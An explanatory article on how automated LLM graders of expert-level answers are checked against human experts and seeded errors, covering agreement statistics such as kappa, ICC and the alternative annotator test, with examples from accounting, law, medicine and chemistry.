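# Checking automated graders of expert-level answers against human experts and deliberately inserted errors

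## What is an automated grader, and what can go wrong with it?

An automated grader is a program that scores or judges a written answer. Today it is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a prompt that specifies what to grade and by what standard. Researchers and AI companies use such graders mainly to grade the answers of other language models. Much of this grading is now in fields where only a specialist can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as medicine, law, accounting and laboratory science. Researchers also call these programs "LLM judges" or "autograders".

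Computers graded prose long before language models existed. In 1966 the psychologist Ellis Page argued that a machine could mark school essays, and two years later he published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. Such programs counted surface features, such as the number of words or subordinate clauses, and put the counts into a formula fitted to essays that people had already scored. Researchers judged the programs by how closely their marks matched a human rater's, which is still the usual test.

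A language model can take grading criteria in ordinary words, so one model can grade many kinds of answer without retraining. The best-known early support for this practice came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they tested it on general chat, with requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and people chose the reply they liked better. When the same researchers had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt. It even misgraded an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answers it was shown misled it. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the figure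 doesn't indicate current error rates. But the answer people like can still differ from the right one, especially where few readers can check.

### A lease question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFF-Bench, a finance benchmark. One of its questions is a small example of the difficulty. On 1 April 2023, a business owner called Abigail starts a two-year lease of telephones for her sales staff. She pays 3,000 dollars at the start, 9,000 on 31 March 2024 and another 9,000 on 31 March 2025. How does the lease affect her financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases? For low-value items such as telephones, the standard allows a business to spread the total rent evenly over the lease period, whatever the payment dates. The experts' reference answer follows.

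- Annual expense: (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = 10,500
- Expense for 2023, with nine months elapsed: 10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875
- Accrual, meaning cost incurred but not yet paid: 7,875 − 3,000 = 4,875

Now take a wrong answer, invented here for illustration:

> Telephones qualify as low-value assets, so Abigail may expense the rentals evenly over the lease term. Total rentals of 21,000 over two years give 10,500 per annum. Eight months of the lease fall within the 2023 financial year, so the expense is 10,500 × 8/12 = 7,000. As she has paid only 3,000, she must also recognise an accrual of 4,000.

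The answer cites the right rule, and every calculation is correct. Its only mistake is the number of months. April to December inclusive is nine months, but subtracting four from twelve gives eight. Both final figures are therefore wrong but consistent with each other, so a grader that only rechecks the arithmetic will miss the error.

### What the grader receives and what it returns

The grader receives at least the question and an answer. Krumdick and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model to identify any mistakes, explain its analysis and finish with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format that a program can read. A variant of the prompt adds the experts' reference answer and tells the model to treat it as always correct. The grader can then compare 7,000 with 7,875. Without the reference, "grading turns back into answering", as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026)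 puts it, because the grader has to do the lease calculation itself.

The simplest output is a pass or fail. The BFF-Bench experts marked a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so the eight-month answer would fail. A grader that returns a score out of 100 might reasonably give the same answer 70 because the method is sound. Someone then has to choose a cut-off to decide whether 70 is a pass.

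Other graders return a preference, either by picking the better of two answers or by ranking a longer list. Zheng and colleagues expected comparisons to pick up subtle differences that single scores miss, and to change less than scores do when the grading model changes. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, since nine models make 36 pairs on every question. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, also warns that a grader may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A more basic drawback for expert work is that the better of two answers can still be wrong. The eight-month answer deserves to beat a worse one, but it still gets Abigail's accounts wrong.

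In the fourth format, the grader gives marks for each criterion in a rubric, which is a list of things the answer must contain or avoid. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation or harmful advice. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points available, with anything below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a lease rubric gave 2 points for the simplified treatment, 2 for the annual figure of 10,500, 3 for the expense, 3 for the accrual, and −2 for a miscounted period. The eight-month answer would earn 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 points out of 10, or 0.2. Without the negative criterion, the same answer would score 0.4, so the result depends partly on how the rubric is written before any grading starts.

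Rubrics in expert fields can be long, with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task in *Xpertbench* (2026). *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives the grader the task, a reference solution and the answer, and asks for separate marks on dimensions that mostly follow the steps of a German legal opinion. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that sub-scores produced in one request reflect a common overall impression of the essay, and that requesting each dimension separately halved this effect.

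### Why anyone relies on it

Expert grading is slow and expensive, and few people are qualified to do it. Each BFF-Bench question and reference answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Grading 1,200 model responses three times each then took 3,600 human verdicts, and every additional model would need a new round. By contrast, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to apply HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 graded 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request. A physician spending a minute on each would need nearly 700 hours.

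Researchers then use the grader's verdicts to make claims about what AI can do. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each paper, a scientist, in nearly every case one of its authors, set the conditions that a follow-up must meet, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked all 135 submissions against them. No submission met every condition, and Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents fall short of the scientists' standard. Requiring a submission to meet every condition makes the result sensitive to small grading errors. If there were 50 conditions and the grader had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a submission on each, independently, a faultless submission would still fail 64% of the time. The finding that no submission passed is probably still correct, because 128 of the 135 lacked adequate files or records,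 a fault that takes comparatively little judgment to spot. Estimates of how close each agent came are less secure. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions on scientific success, the share of GPT-6 Astra's own submissions that passed that part rose from zero to 27%.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

A pass/fail grader can go wrong by passing an incorrect answer, such as the eight-month one, or by rejecting a correct answer, such as the nine-month one.

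| | Grader rejects the answer | Grader passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is flawed** (eight months) | Flaw caught | Flaw missed |
| **The answer is sound** (nine months) | False alarm | Sound answer accepted |

Each row yields one rate:

- Detection rate = flaws caught / all flawed answers
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / all sound answers

If a grader checks 200 answers, 50 flawed and 150 sound, and rejects 40 of the flawed ones and 15 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed to judge a grader, because it could detect every flaw by rejecting every answer, or avoid all false alarms by passing every answer. Accuracy alone can also mislead, since a program that passed all 200 answers without reading them would be right about 75% of them.

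The names for these rates vary between fields. Medical researchers call the detection rate sensitivity, and they call one minus the false-alarm rate specificity. Krumdick and colleagues use "false positive" for a flawed answer that the grader passes, which is a missed flaw in the table above. Their false-positive rate is therefore one minus the detection rate.

The table also works for the other formats, with some adjustment. With numerical scores, both rates depend on the cut-off, because raising it catches more flawed answers but also rejects more sound ones. With a rubric, each criterion has its own table. The table suits preferences poorly, because picking the better of two answers doesn't show whether either is sound. Researchers can instead pair a sound answer with a flawed one and count how often the grader picks the sound one.

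### The same verdict and the right verdict

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same grader can pass an answer once and fail it the next time. Reliability is the degree to which a grader returns the same verdict when the grading is repeated. Validity is the degree to which the verdict is right. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) defines validity more exactly as whether the scores support their intended use. For example, a grader might be valid for ranking ten models but not for approving a single set of accounts.

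Reliability is much easier to measure than validity because it takes no experts. High reliability is common but can mislead, since a grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small, older models score 300 short responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Llama also scored the responses an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Current graders are far stronger than these two, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found the same problem in a larger study, *Reliability without Validity*. Of the 21 graders they tested in about 541,000 judgments, two had reliability above 0.95 even though the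 order of the answers strongly influenced their choices.

Averaging repeated gradings does not fix this. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a fixed bias plus random noise. Averaging *n* runs shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √*n* but leaves the bias unchanged. For example, a grader that miscounts the months in Abigail's lease the same way each time will pass the wrong answer on every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that repeated calls made essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

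Agreement among several graders also doesn't guarantee that their grades are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model graders agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but their grades did not track the humans' consensus.

Reliability still matters, because a verdict that changes from run to run cannot be right every time. How reliable a grader appears also depends on which verdicts are compared. Lee and colleagues graded 52 submissions four times with each of two models. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the submissions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was more consistent on individual rubric items, but when its verdicts changed, they more often did so on items that decided the outcome. GPT-6 Astra also gave the same verdict in all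 four runs on whether each submission was both honest and complete, because it passed none of them.

### Three ways to check a grader

The most direct way to check an automated grader is to have domain experts grade the same sample of answers and compare the verdicts. This tests the grader on the kind of answers it will be used to grade, including their naturally occurring errors. But experts overlook things and disagree, even about questions designed to have one clear answer. In the BFF-Bench study, three annotators reached no usable consensus on 14% of the responses. A mismatch between grader and expert may therefore be the expert's mistake, so researchers usually compare the grader's rate of agreement with experts to expert–expert agreement, the rate at which two experts agree on the same answers.

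Experts can do their work before grading begins by writing or checking one good reference answer per question. Researchers can then add that answer to the grader's prompt and see how much the verdicts change, which indicates how much the grader had been relying on its own, possibly mistaken, solution. They can also have the grader assess the reference answer as if a model had written it. The grader should pass it, so a rejection is a false alarm unless the experts made a mistake.

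A researcher can also test a grader with seeded errors, by inserting a known mistake into a sound answer and counting how often the grader catches it. The eight-month answer is an example. The nine-month original is its clean control, an unaltered answer used to check whether the grader reports errors that aren't there. Because the researcher knows what and where the mistake is, the detection rate doesn't depend on an expert having noticed it. The method resembles mutation testing, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s. In mutation testing, the tester makes small deliberate changes to a working program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counts how many of them the program's tests expose. Mutation testing assumes that planted faults resemble the ones programmers make unaided, and seeding errors in expert answers requires the same assumption about the mistakes of models and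 people.

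## How is agreement between a grader and experts measured?

To measure agreement, domain experts and the automated grader mark the same sample of answers. The sample should be as hard as the answers the grader will later grade, because agreement on easy answers may not carry over to harder ones. The experts work without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's, since these could sway them. Each answer needs several experts, because one expert's verdict can't show how much experts differ.

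*BenGER*, the German law benchmark, followed this procedure on a small scale. For each of 15 exam cases, the researchers chose one solution written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each of the 45 solutions blind, using the same rubric as the automated grader. Each case's author also graded the solutions, but the researchers excluded those marks when measuring agreement among the reviewers, because the author already had a particular solution in mind.

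The researchers can then keep the experts' verdicts on each answer separate or combine them, usually by majority vote or by averaging scores. Combining is convenient because it leaves one verdict per answer to compare the grader with. But a majority vote treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict, so a grader loses as much for agreeing with the outvoted expert on a hard case as for contradicting all three experts on an easy one.

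### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which grader and expert give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. If both sides pass nearly everything, they will agree on most answers even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The raw agreement observed in the sample is p_o. Chance agreement, p_e, is how often the grader and the experts would match if each side gave verdicts at random but kept its usual shares of passes and fails. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the calculation for two sets of 100 answers with the same observed agreement.

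| | Mostly "correct" verdicts | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 82 | 42 |
| Only the grader says correct | 8 | 8 |
| Only the expert says correct | 8 | 8 |
| Both say incorrect | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68 |

If the expert is always right, the grader in the first column caught 2 of 10 flawed answers, a detection rate of 20%, and the grader in the second column caught 42 of 50, or 84%. This difference shows up in kappa but not in raw agreement.

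But kappa also changes with the mix of answers, even when the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The grader in the second column has a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, it will catch 84 flaws and raise 144 false alarms. Raw agreement is still 84%, but kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.43. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to report the two rates alongside kappa.

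Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can be calculated even when some experts skipped some answers.

Ordinary kappa also treats all mismatches alike, which suits pass/fail verdicts but not grades. Suppose an expert and a grader each rate 30 answers as fail, 40 as borderline and 30 as pass, and they match on 80 of the 100. Kappa is 0.70 whether the other 20 ratings differ by one grade or confuse fail with pass. Weighted kappa weights each mismatch by its size, divides the weighted total by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from one. With the common squared weights, a one-grade mismatch counts as 1 and a two-grade mismatch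 as 4. Weighted kappa is then 0.83 if all 20 mismatches are by one grade, and 0.33 if they all confuse fail with pass.

### Correlated but too generous

With scores out of 100, exact matches are rare, so researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how similarly the grader and the experts rank the answers. Neither changes if the grader adds the same number of points to every score. Suppose experts give five answers 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a grader gives them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Both correlations are 1, though every score is 20 points too high. With a pass mark of 70, the experts pass two answers and the grader passes four.

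The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does penalise a constant offset. It comes in several versions. The one written ICC(2,1) is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC(2,1) = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_residual)

V_raters is the variance due to some raters being more generous than others, and V_residual is the remaining variance. In the example, V_answers is 250, V_raters is 200 and V_residual is 0, so the ICC is 250/450, or 0.56.

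A related version, ICC(2,k), measures the reliability of the average of *k* raters. It is higher than the single-rater figure whenever the raters agree better than chance but not perfectly. *BenGER* reports an ICC of 0.84 for its reviewers. If that is for an average of three reviewers, the figure for one is about 0.64. The single-reviewer figure is the relevant one for judging whether a program can stand in for a single expert.

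Several statistics together measure agreement better than any one alone. The main grader in *BenGER*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, gave scores that correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. On a 100-point scale, its scores were on average only 0.01 points below the reviewers' because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, but its score for a single solution was typically off by 10.8 points.

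### A second expert as the yardstick

A miss of 10.8 points is less large than it sounds, because the highest and lowest reviewers' scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. Law examiners often differ this much. In an experiment by Hufeld (2024) that *BenGER* cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and the range of marks for one exam averaged 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. No program could agree closely with all 23 graders. Agreeing with an expert on 80% of answers is therefore poor where experts agree with each other on 95%, but respectable where they agree on 80%.

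A grader's agreement with experts has to be measured in the same way as the experts' agreement with one another. Suppose each expert's score is the answer's true quality plus independent random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Two experts' scores then correlate at 0.50, but one expert's scores correlate at 0.61 with the average of three others, because averaging cancels some of the error. If researchers compare a grader with the average of several experts, but compare the experts with one another individually, a grader that is as good as an expert will appear better.

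If two experts hardly agree, almost any grader can match their level of agreement, even by guessing, so a match shows little about the grader. The more useful finding is that the task or the instructions are unclear. High agreement doesn't prove correctness, since the experts may all have overlooked the same mistake.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes/no answer to whether a grader is close enough to the experts. The test compares the grader with each expert in turn, using the other experts as the standard.

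1. At least three experts grade the same answers. Fifty to a hundred answers are enough in most cases.
2. The researchers set one expert aside. On each answer, they compare that expert's verdict with those of the remaining experts, and do the same with the grader's verdict. For pass/fail verdicts, closeness is the share of remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For scores, it is the distance from theirs.
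3. They calculate two shares. ρ_f is the share of answers on which the grader is at least as close to the remaining experts as the set-aside expert is. ρ_h is the share on which the set-aside expert is at least as close as the grader. A tie counts towards both.
4. They test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The tolerance ε is the shortfall they will accept because the grader is cheaper. If the result is significant, the grader "wins" against that expert.
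5. They repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests at once. The winning rate ω is the share of experts against whom the grader wins, and the grader passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 answers the grader and the set-aside expert tie on 80, the grader is closer on 8 and the expert is closer on 12. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92. With ε = 0.2, the grader's deficit of 0.04 is reliably smaller than ε (p ≈ 0.0003), so the grader wins although the expert did slightly better. With ε = 0.1, the same data give p ≈ 0.09, and the grader doesn't win.

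The outcome depends heavily on ε, and a larger value is more lenient, although *BenGER* mistakenly describes 0.2 as stricter than 0.15. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, arguing that experts cost more to replace and are more reliable. This gives graders the most leeway in the fields where a wrong verdict may do the most harm. In their trials on ten datasets, nearly every model they examined failed when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every one passed when it was above 0.3. They allow researchers to choose another ε if they can justify it, and to demand a higher ω where the stakes are high.

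When most answers are sound, a grader can pass the test without catching any flaws. If three experts agree on 100 answers, 10 of them flawed, a program that marks every answer sound ties with each expert on 90 and loses on 10. Its deficit of 0.10 is significantly less than 0.2, so it wins against all three experts and passes the test with ω = 1. Something similar happened in the trials. Experts had rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of their ratings were 5. Mistral 7B, a small model whose ratings across the whole dataset correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s. Stronger models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues consider it an advantage that the test captures this match in the distribution of ratings, but they also offer a version that gives rare ratings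 more weight. If the 10 flawed answers together count as much as the 90 sound ones, the program that marks everything sound has a deficit of 0.5 and fails.

A grader can also pass on a whole rubric while failing on parts of it. When the models rated images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each aspect separately.

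The paper also proves that, for categorical verdicts such as pass/fail, a grader does best on this test by always reproducing the experts' majority vote. A grader that catches an error most of the experts missed scores lower for it, so the test can justify replacing an expert but can't show that the grader is better than the panel.

### A successor that uses panel agreement

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) modifies the original test, which needs the same experts to grade every answer and is therefore often impractical. All three researchers who developed the original test are on the team. The new test draws three human verdicts for each answer, replaces one with the grader's, and compares the panel's Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this many times on random resamples of the answers. The grader passes if the swap lowers alpha by no more than a set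 margin in at least about 95% of the resamples. By default, that margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

This test also catches the program that passes every answer. Three experts in perfect agreement have an alpha of 1, so the margin is zero. Replacing one of them with the program lowers alpha to about 0.47, so the program fails.

In simulations, where the true verdicts are known, graders that were more accurate than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Most of these tasks, such as judging irony or the sentiment of restaurant reviews, were very different from expert grading, so we can't infer much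 about medicine or accounting from the pass rate. Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another, since every model passed on the restaurant reviews and none passed on four other datasets.

A grader that guesses can still pass this test if the experts barely agree. Two of the three pairs in the mixed panel then contain a random verdict, so alpha falls by roughly two-thirds. If alpha was 0.5, the loss is about 0.33, far more than the margin of 0.05, and the grader fails. But if alpha was only 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, and the grader passes. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random graders began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test unless agreement is at least 0.2. That is only the minimum for a meaningful test, and a panel of accountants with an alpha of 0.2 would still be a poor standard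 for judging accounts.

*BenGER* applied the original test to expert-level answers, with ε = 0.15. On the human-written solutions, two of the six automated graders, GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed, each winning against three of the five reviewers. On the model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against none, and the winning rate dropped for all six graders.

These results are uncertain. Each reviewer had scored between 7 and 21 of the solutions in the test, well below the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's ω of 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The failure on model-written solutions is also uncertain, because there were only 15 of them, about nine per reviewer, and a test that requires significant evidence in the grader's favour will often fail a good grader on so few. However, the grader's correlation with the reviewers was also lower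 on model-written solutions, 0.64 against 0.76, which suggests that the difference is at least partly real. This difference matters because most automated graders are meant to grade model-written answers.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Majority votes and averages treat disagreement among experts as error around a single true verdict, which researchers call the gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that for many grading tasks no such verdict exists. Suppose a doctor judging whether a reply to a patient is "sufficiently cautious" thinks that yes and no are both reasonable, but the form accepts only one answer. People may tend to choose one answer in such cases and language models the other, and researchers will then count this difference in habit as a grading error.

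Scoring graders against labels from experts who were forced to choose can rank the graders in the wrong order. For example, out of 100 answers, 60 might have one clearly right verdict, while experts consider both pass and fail defensible for the other 40 but pick "pass" when forced to choose. Grader A gets all 60 clear cases right and marks the 40 open ones "fail". Grader B gets 45 of the clear cases right and marks the 40 open ones "pass". B matches the gold labels on 85% of answers and A on only 60%, even though all of A's verdicts are defensible and 15 of B's are not.

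As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Forced choices don't provide this information. If 60 of 100 experts choose "pass", there could be 60 who accept only "pass" and 40 who accept only "fail", or 100 who would accept either. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes a proof that researchers can recover response sets from forced choices only if the options cover every case, for instance by including a "maybe" that raters must choose when they consider both verdicts reasonable. Adding such an option takes little effort, and in the paper's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options selected graders as well as three ratings per item without one.

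Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by its agreement with forced choices gave one that performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than the grader their method selected. The size of the effect depends on how often raters would have accepted a second verdict, which older datasets don't record. For a case study of toxic comments in the earlier version of the paper, the researchers therefore had to assume a probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If that probability was 0.2 or less, selecting by forced-choice agreement gave the best of five models. At 0.3, it gave a model that matched the human raters' decisions on 55% of comments, while another model matched them on 84%.

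The objection applies to only some expert grading. Guerdan and colleagues accept that a gold label is appropriate where each item has a single correct rating, and much technical work is like this. For example, if Abigail's expense for 2023 is 7,875 dollars, an accountant who accepts an answer of 7,000 dollars has made a mistake. The remedy is to have the experts recheck the calculation rather than record both verdicts as reasonable.

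Experts can agree on the right answer to a question and still disagree about whether a response is correct. Suppose a response gives 7,875 and 4,875 but never explains why Abigail may spread the rent evenly. One expert might pass it because the figures are right, and another might fail it because the reasoning is missing. Grading for technical correctness leaves room for this disagreement unless the instructions also specify which faults count. The BFF-Bench rule did so by marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. In a legal opinion or a treatment plan, some rubric items will be clear-cut, such as whether a statutory deadline is correct, but others, such as "appropriate depth of discussion", will allow two defensible marks.

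### Agreement about models and agreement about answers

All the measures so far compare verdicts on single answers, which is item-level agreement. Developers often want to know only which of several models is best on average. For that they need system-level agreement, which they measure by averaging each model's scores from each grader and checking whether two graders rank the models in the same order. The two kinds of agreement can differ widely.

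*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) used Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to grade the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The grading was repeated at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, producing 105,600 gradings. The graders' rankings of the 32 models correlated at 0.99. On individual responses, the average correlation between two graders was 0.72, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is also lowered when some graders give higher scores overall than others, was 0.67.

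Most of the gap comes from averaging, which shrinks a random error of one point per answer to about a tenth of a point over 100 answers. The models were also easy to rank because their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, and eight of them were raw models without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The same graders would probably agree less on the order of ten models of similar quality. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, because 0.99 is a rank correlation and 0.72 is a Pearson correlation.

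Agreement was lowest for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, with an ICC of 0.38. Song and colleagues think that the graders rely on surface features such as formatting and confident tone, which separate bad writing from good but not good from excellent. A narrow range of scores could also account for some of the drop. If a model's answers are all fairly good, their scores lie close together, and correlations and ICCs fall even when the graders differ by the same number of points.

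An example from Song and colleagues supports the view that graders can share a blind spot. The task was to write an investment pitch for a Chinese education start-up, set after 2021. The response proposed for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren, which China had banned in 2021. All three graders scored it above 9 out of 10. When each grader had to write down relevant background knowledge and its own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini's was 9.9. The graders agreed less, but two of them scored the response more accurately.

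Part of the agreement between graders can also come from shared instructions. In a further experiment on the answers of two models, the average correlations between graders were only 0.22 and 0.25 when each grader wrote its own rubric. They rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when all graders used the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", but still wrote their own criteria.

Song and colleagues compared the graders only with one another. They acknowledge that they had no expert verdicts, so neither the 0.99 nor the 0.72 measures how often a grader was right.

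*BenGER* has a similar gap, because its experts graded too few model-written solutions to confirm the automated graders' ranking of 12 legal AI systems. They graded only 15, little more than one per system. The other five automated graders ranked the systems much as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, but four of the six had failed the replacement test even on human-written solutions. To check the ranking, experts would have to grade enough answers from every system to estimate its average score. Having the automated graders grade more answers wouldn't help if they all favour one system's style.

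## How closely do graders agree with experts?

Published studies report very different levels of agreement between graders and experts. In some, a grader agreed with a specialist as often as a second specialist did. In another, a grader's ranking of four medical AI systems matched the physicians' ranking less closely than a random ordering would on average. The studies differ in their rubrics, who wrote the answers, and how much the experts agreed with each other, all of which affect the result.

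*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a model can agree with experts less often than they agree with one another. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two model answers to 25 questions in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists.

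The written reasons for each choice suggest why GPT-4 and the experts disagreed. Experts objected to harmful advice, such as an answer that used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to praise an answer for being detailed. Later studies have found similar faults in much stronger models.

### Graders that match a second expert

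Automated graders match experts most clearly in law and finance. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks that lawyers and finance professionals based on their own work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three automated graders read answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked each criterion as met or not met. Each expert and each grader gave roughly 3,500 verdicts, based on the benchmark's average of nearly 18 criteria per task. The two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both had an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had 0.54.

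The comparison is fair because every figure pairs one rater with one expert. Macro F1, another measure of agreement, gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. On this measure the experts scored slightly higher, 0.81 against 0.80, so the result is best read as a tie. Agreement was moderate in both cases. If raters judge about half the criteria to be met, a kappa of 0.60 means they disagree on one criterion in five.

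The rubrics also left the graders relatively little to decide. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to cover a single point and contain all the information needed to mark it. One of their examples deducts points from an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where that section is irrelevant. Only a tax specialist would know it is irrelevant, but the specialist who wrote the criterion had already determined that, so the grader only has to check whether the answer discusses it. The match therefore shows that a model can apply an expert's criteria about as consistently as another expert can, but not that the model could have written them.

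In chemistry, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) found that automated graders matched experts on one scale but fell short on another. Ten AI agents had to identify which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated catalytic reaction by choosing up to five experiments in sequence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2, and two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 of the same passages. The table gives the rank correlations between scores for individual passages.

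| What the raters scored | Graders and chemist 1 | Graders and chemist 2 | Chemist 1 and chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent predict how the result would differ between mechanisms? | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Does the proposed experiment test the difference the agent has identified? | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

A rater can find a prediction in the text, for example that the reaction will slow down early under one mechanism but not under another. To judge the experiment, the rater has to work out whether it would distinguish the two mechanisms. That may be why the graders did worse on the second scale. But there were only 60 passages, and the confidence intervals overlap. The graders also had a small advantage on both scales, because their scores were averages of two models' scores, while each chemist's score was one person's judgment.

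When Kuroki and colleagues told the agents to spell out each step of their reasoning, the average prediction score rose for all nine models they tried, but none became detectably better at identifying the mechanism. The graders may have recognised well-written predictions much as the chemists did, but writing better predictions didn't lead the agents to run better experiments.

A third comparison appears to favor the grader. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports that an automated system had written about language models. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual judgments, while two experts who had seen the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time.

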